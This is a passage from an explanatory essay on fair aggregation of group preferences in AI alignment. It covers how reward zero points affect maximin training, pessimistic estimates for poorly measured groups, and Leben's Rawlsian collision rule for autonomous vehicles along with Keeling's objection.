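The first row is also an exception to the formula. When groups want opposite things, more than one group can decide the result, contrary to Huang and colleagues' claim that a single group always does. Experts have the lowest $T$, but training for them alone would give 73% short answers and leave beginners with an expected reward of 0.54, below the experts' 0.73. The best compromise is 67% short answers, which gives both groups an expected reward of 0.67. The effect of the constant doesn't depend on Huang and colleagues' claim, because the last column comes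 from solving the maximin problem directly.

The common unit is also an assumption. If experts choose more carelessly than beginners, their choices will be closer to 50–50, so the fitted differences between their rewards will be smaller even if they care just as much about the answers.

The experiments with Tulu2-7B could not have exposed the problem because they measured success by how often each group's judge preferred the new answers to the original model's, and that rate doesn't depend on the zero point of the rewards. They show that training raised both groups' win rates, but not that the group with the lowest reward at each step was the worst-off.

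### Choosing a zero point

A developer can use a rule to set the constant instead of choosing it arbitrarily. The table applies some simple rules to the beginners and experts.

| Rule | What it treats as equal for both groups | Short answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's worst answer counts as 0 | Their worst answers | 67% |
| Each group's best answer counts as 0 | Their best answers | 33% |
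| Worst answer counts as 0 and best as 1 | Both their worst and their best answers | 50% |
| Average reward from the original model counts as 0 | How well the original model serves them | 50% |

Each rule gives a definite result by assuming that the groups are equally well off in some situation, but the choices can't show whether this assumption is true. The third rule is a version of the zero-one rule that Hausman discussed.

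Xiong and Singh adopt a form of the last rule, requiring every reward to have the same average under a chosen baseline model. Huang and colleagues use a related method for safety, requiring the trained model to beat the original by a set margin on each safety measure, so any constant added to a measure cancels out. If applied to groups, both methods would measure each group's gain.

Gains are a poor guide to who is badly off. Suppose a new model raises one group from 2 to 4 and leaves another at 8. A rule that maximises the smallest gain will then give priority to the second group because it gained less, even though it is twice as high on the scale, while leximin would still favour the first group.

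Measuring gains also favors the status quo. In the example, any increase in short answers harms beginners and any decrease harms experts, so the highest achievable minimum gain is zero and training leaves the model unchanged. A model that originally gave detailed answers 90% of the time would continue to do so. With more kinds of answer, some change might help both groups, but training would still reject any change that made either group worse off than before.

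*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) measures each person's welfare as the gain over choosing at random between the two options on offer. Protecting the worst-off person is a special case of its method for limiting harm. A random baseline doesn't favour whoever the existing model already serves, but it depends on the options. If both options are bad for someone, their baseline is low, and choosing the less bad one counts as a gain.

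Another approach assumes that an outside option, such as getting no answer, is worth zero to everyone. Aouad and colleagues make this assumption, but it has little effect there because a ranking by average utility doesn't depend on anyone's zero point. It would matter a great deal for maximin. Someone with a good doctor loses little if a chatbot won't answer a medical question, while someone without one may lose a lot. Treating both as equally well off without an answer hides the difference in welfare that matters for leximin.

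The model used by Zhong and colleagues appears to avoid the problem by adding the same constant to every party's reward. Each reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features plus that constant. But suppose someone adds 1 to one feature of every answer. All comparisons stay the same, because the change cancels, while each party's reward shifts by whatever weight that party gives the feature. The zero points therefore depend on how someone happened to number the features. (This follows from the model's equations. Zhong and colleagues themselves note that different constants can lead to different best policies, and that their guarantees hold only for a fixed choice.)

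More comparisons won't help a developer compare welfare levels across groups, because each one is about a difference. That requires another kind of evidence, such as how often members of each group manage to do what they came to do. This success rate would be a proxy for welfare, but at least a rate of zero means the same thing for every group.

### Pessimism about poorly measured groups

Even with comparable rewards, noise remains. A developer who picks the model with the highest estimated minimum may pick one whose estimates happen to be too high. Zhong and colleagues guard against this by judging each policy by the lowest value that the data leave plausible:

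$$\hat{J}(\pi) = \min_m \; \min_{\theta_m \in C_m} E\big[R_{\theta_m}(s, \pi(s))\big]$$

For each party $m$, the set $C_m$ contains the preference weights $\theta_m$ that fit that party's choices well enough. The inner minimum gives a cautious estimate of the party's reward under the policy $\pi$, and the outer minimum finds the party with the lowest estimate. Training then picks the policy that makes that lowest estimate as high as possible.

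They prove that, with high probability, the true minimum under the chosen policy falls short of the best achievable by at most a constant times

$$C^* \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2 \log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons from each party, $M$ the number of parties, $d$ the number of features, $r$ the number of underlying dimensions, shared by all parties, along which preferences vary, and $\delta$ the chance that the guarantee fails. Four times as much data halves the bound. The factor $C^*$ measures how poorly the data cover the best policy. Its value is set by the party with the worst coverage, so plenty of data about most parties can't make up for very little about one.

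This caution can make the group with the least precise estimate look like the worst-off. Suppose one group has an estimated reward of 0.6, give or take 0.1, and another has 0.8, give or take 0.4. The lower bounds are 0.5 and 0.4, so the second group gets priority. If these are ordinary 95% margins and the developer knows nothing else about the groups, there is about an 83% chance that the second group is better off.

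It can also select a policy that looks worse for everyone:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Lowest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Policy Y | 0.50 ± 0.05 | 0.60 ± 0.10 | 0.45 |

The cautious rule picks Y, although both groups have higher estimates under X. That may be wise if a reward of 0.4 would be a disaster for group 2, but it is less sensible if the margin is wide only because few members of group 2 have been asked about answers like X's.

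Shrinkage moves estimates towards the average, so it has the opposite effect and can hide someone who is destitute. Which error is worse depends on why the data are scarce. If a model has few comparisons from a group because it serves that group badly, a low estimate may be closer to the truth than a shrunken one. A developer could also use cautious estimates to reject risky policies and central estimates to decide which group is worst off. In either case, more data would be useful for a group that gets priority mainly because its margin of error is wide.

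The evidence for this method is mostly mathematical. Zhong and colleagues ran simulations with 24 invented parties, half of which supplied twice as many comparisons as the others. The policies were trained to maximize the product of the parties' rewards, not the lowest reward. The lowest reward was still higher under these policies than under those from a single pooled reward model. The guarantees assume that people report their preferences honestly, and the paper cites later work by Kleine Buening and colleagues showing that people can sometimes gain by misreporting them.

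### Survival chances in car collisions

In *A Rawlsian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), the philosopher Derek Leben proposed a rule for self-driving cars that can't avoid putting someone at risk. The car estimates each person's chance of survival, a quantity with a natural zero, under each possible manoeuvre. It then chooses the manoeuvre that makes the lowest of these chances as high as possible. Leben reached this rule by applying Rawls's argument about people who don't know their place in society to the people in a collision.

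A 10% chance of survival means the same thing for a pedestrian as for a passenger, so nobody can shift one person's numbers by an arbitrary constant. But survival chance is a narrow measure of welfare, because it treats a broken arm and a lifelong disability alike.

Geoff Keeling replied in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), objecting that the rule gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-off. An invented case shows the force of the objection:

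| | Pedestrian | Each of five other people | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight on | 10% | 99% | 0.95 |
| Swerve | 12% | 12% | 5.28 |

Under maximin, the car should swerve, because that raises the lowest chance of survival from 10% to 12%. Swerving also raises the expected number of deaths by more than four. A self-interested person with an equal chance of being any of the six would prefer the car to drive straight on, because they would then have an 84% chance of survival instead of 12%. Harsanyi made the same kind of objection to Rawls.

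A defender of maximin could reply that nobody should have to accept a lower chance of survival to make people who are already safer even safer. But the car has only estimates of these chances, and if the errors in its two lowest estimates are independent, each with a standard error of 3 percentage points, it will put the two in the wrong order about 32% of the time. The other five people's chances of survival would then depend on an error of a few points in the estimates for someone else.
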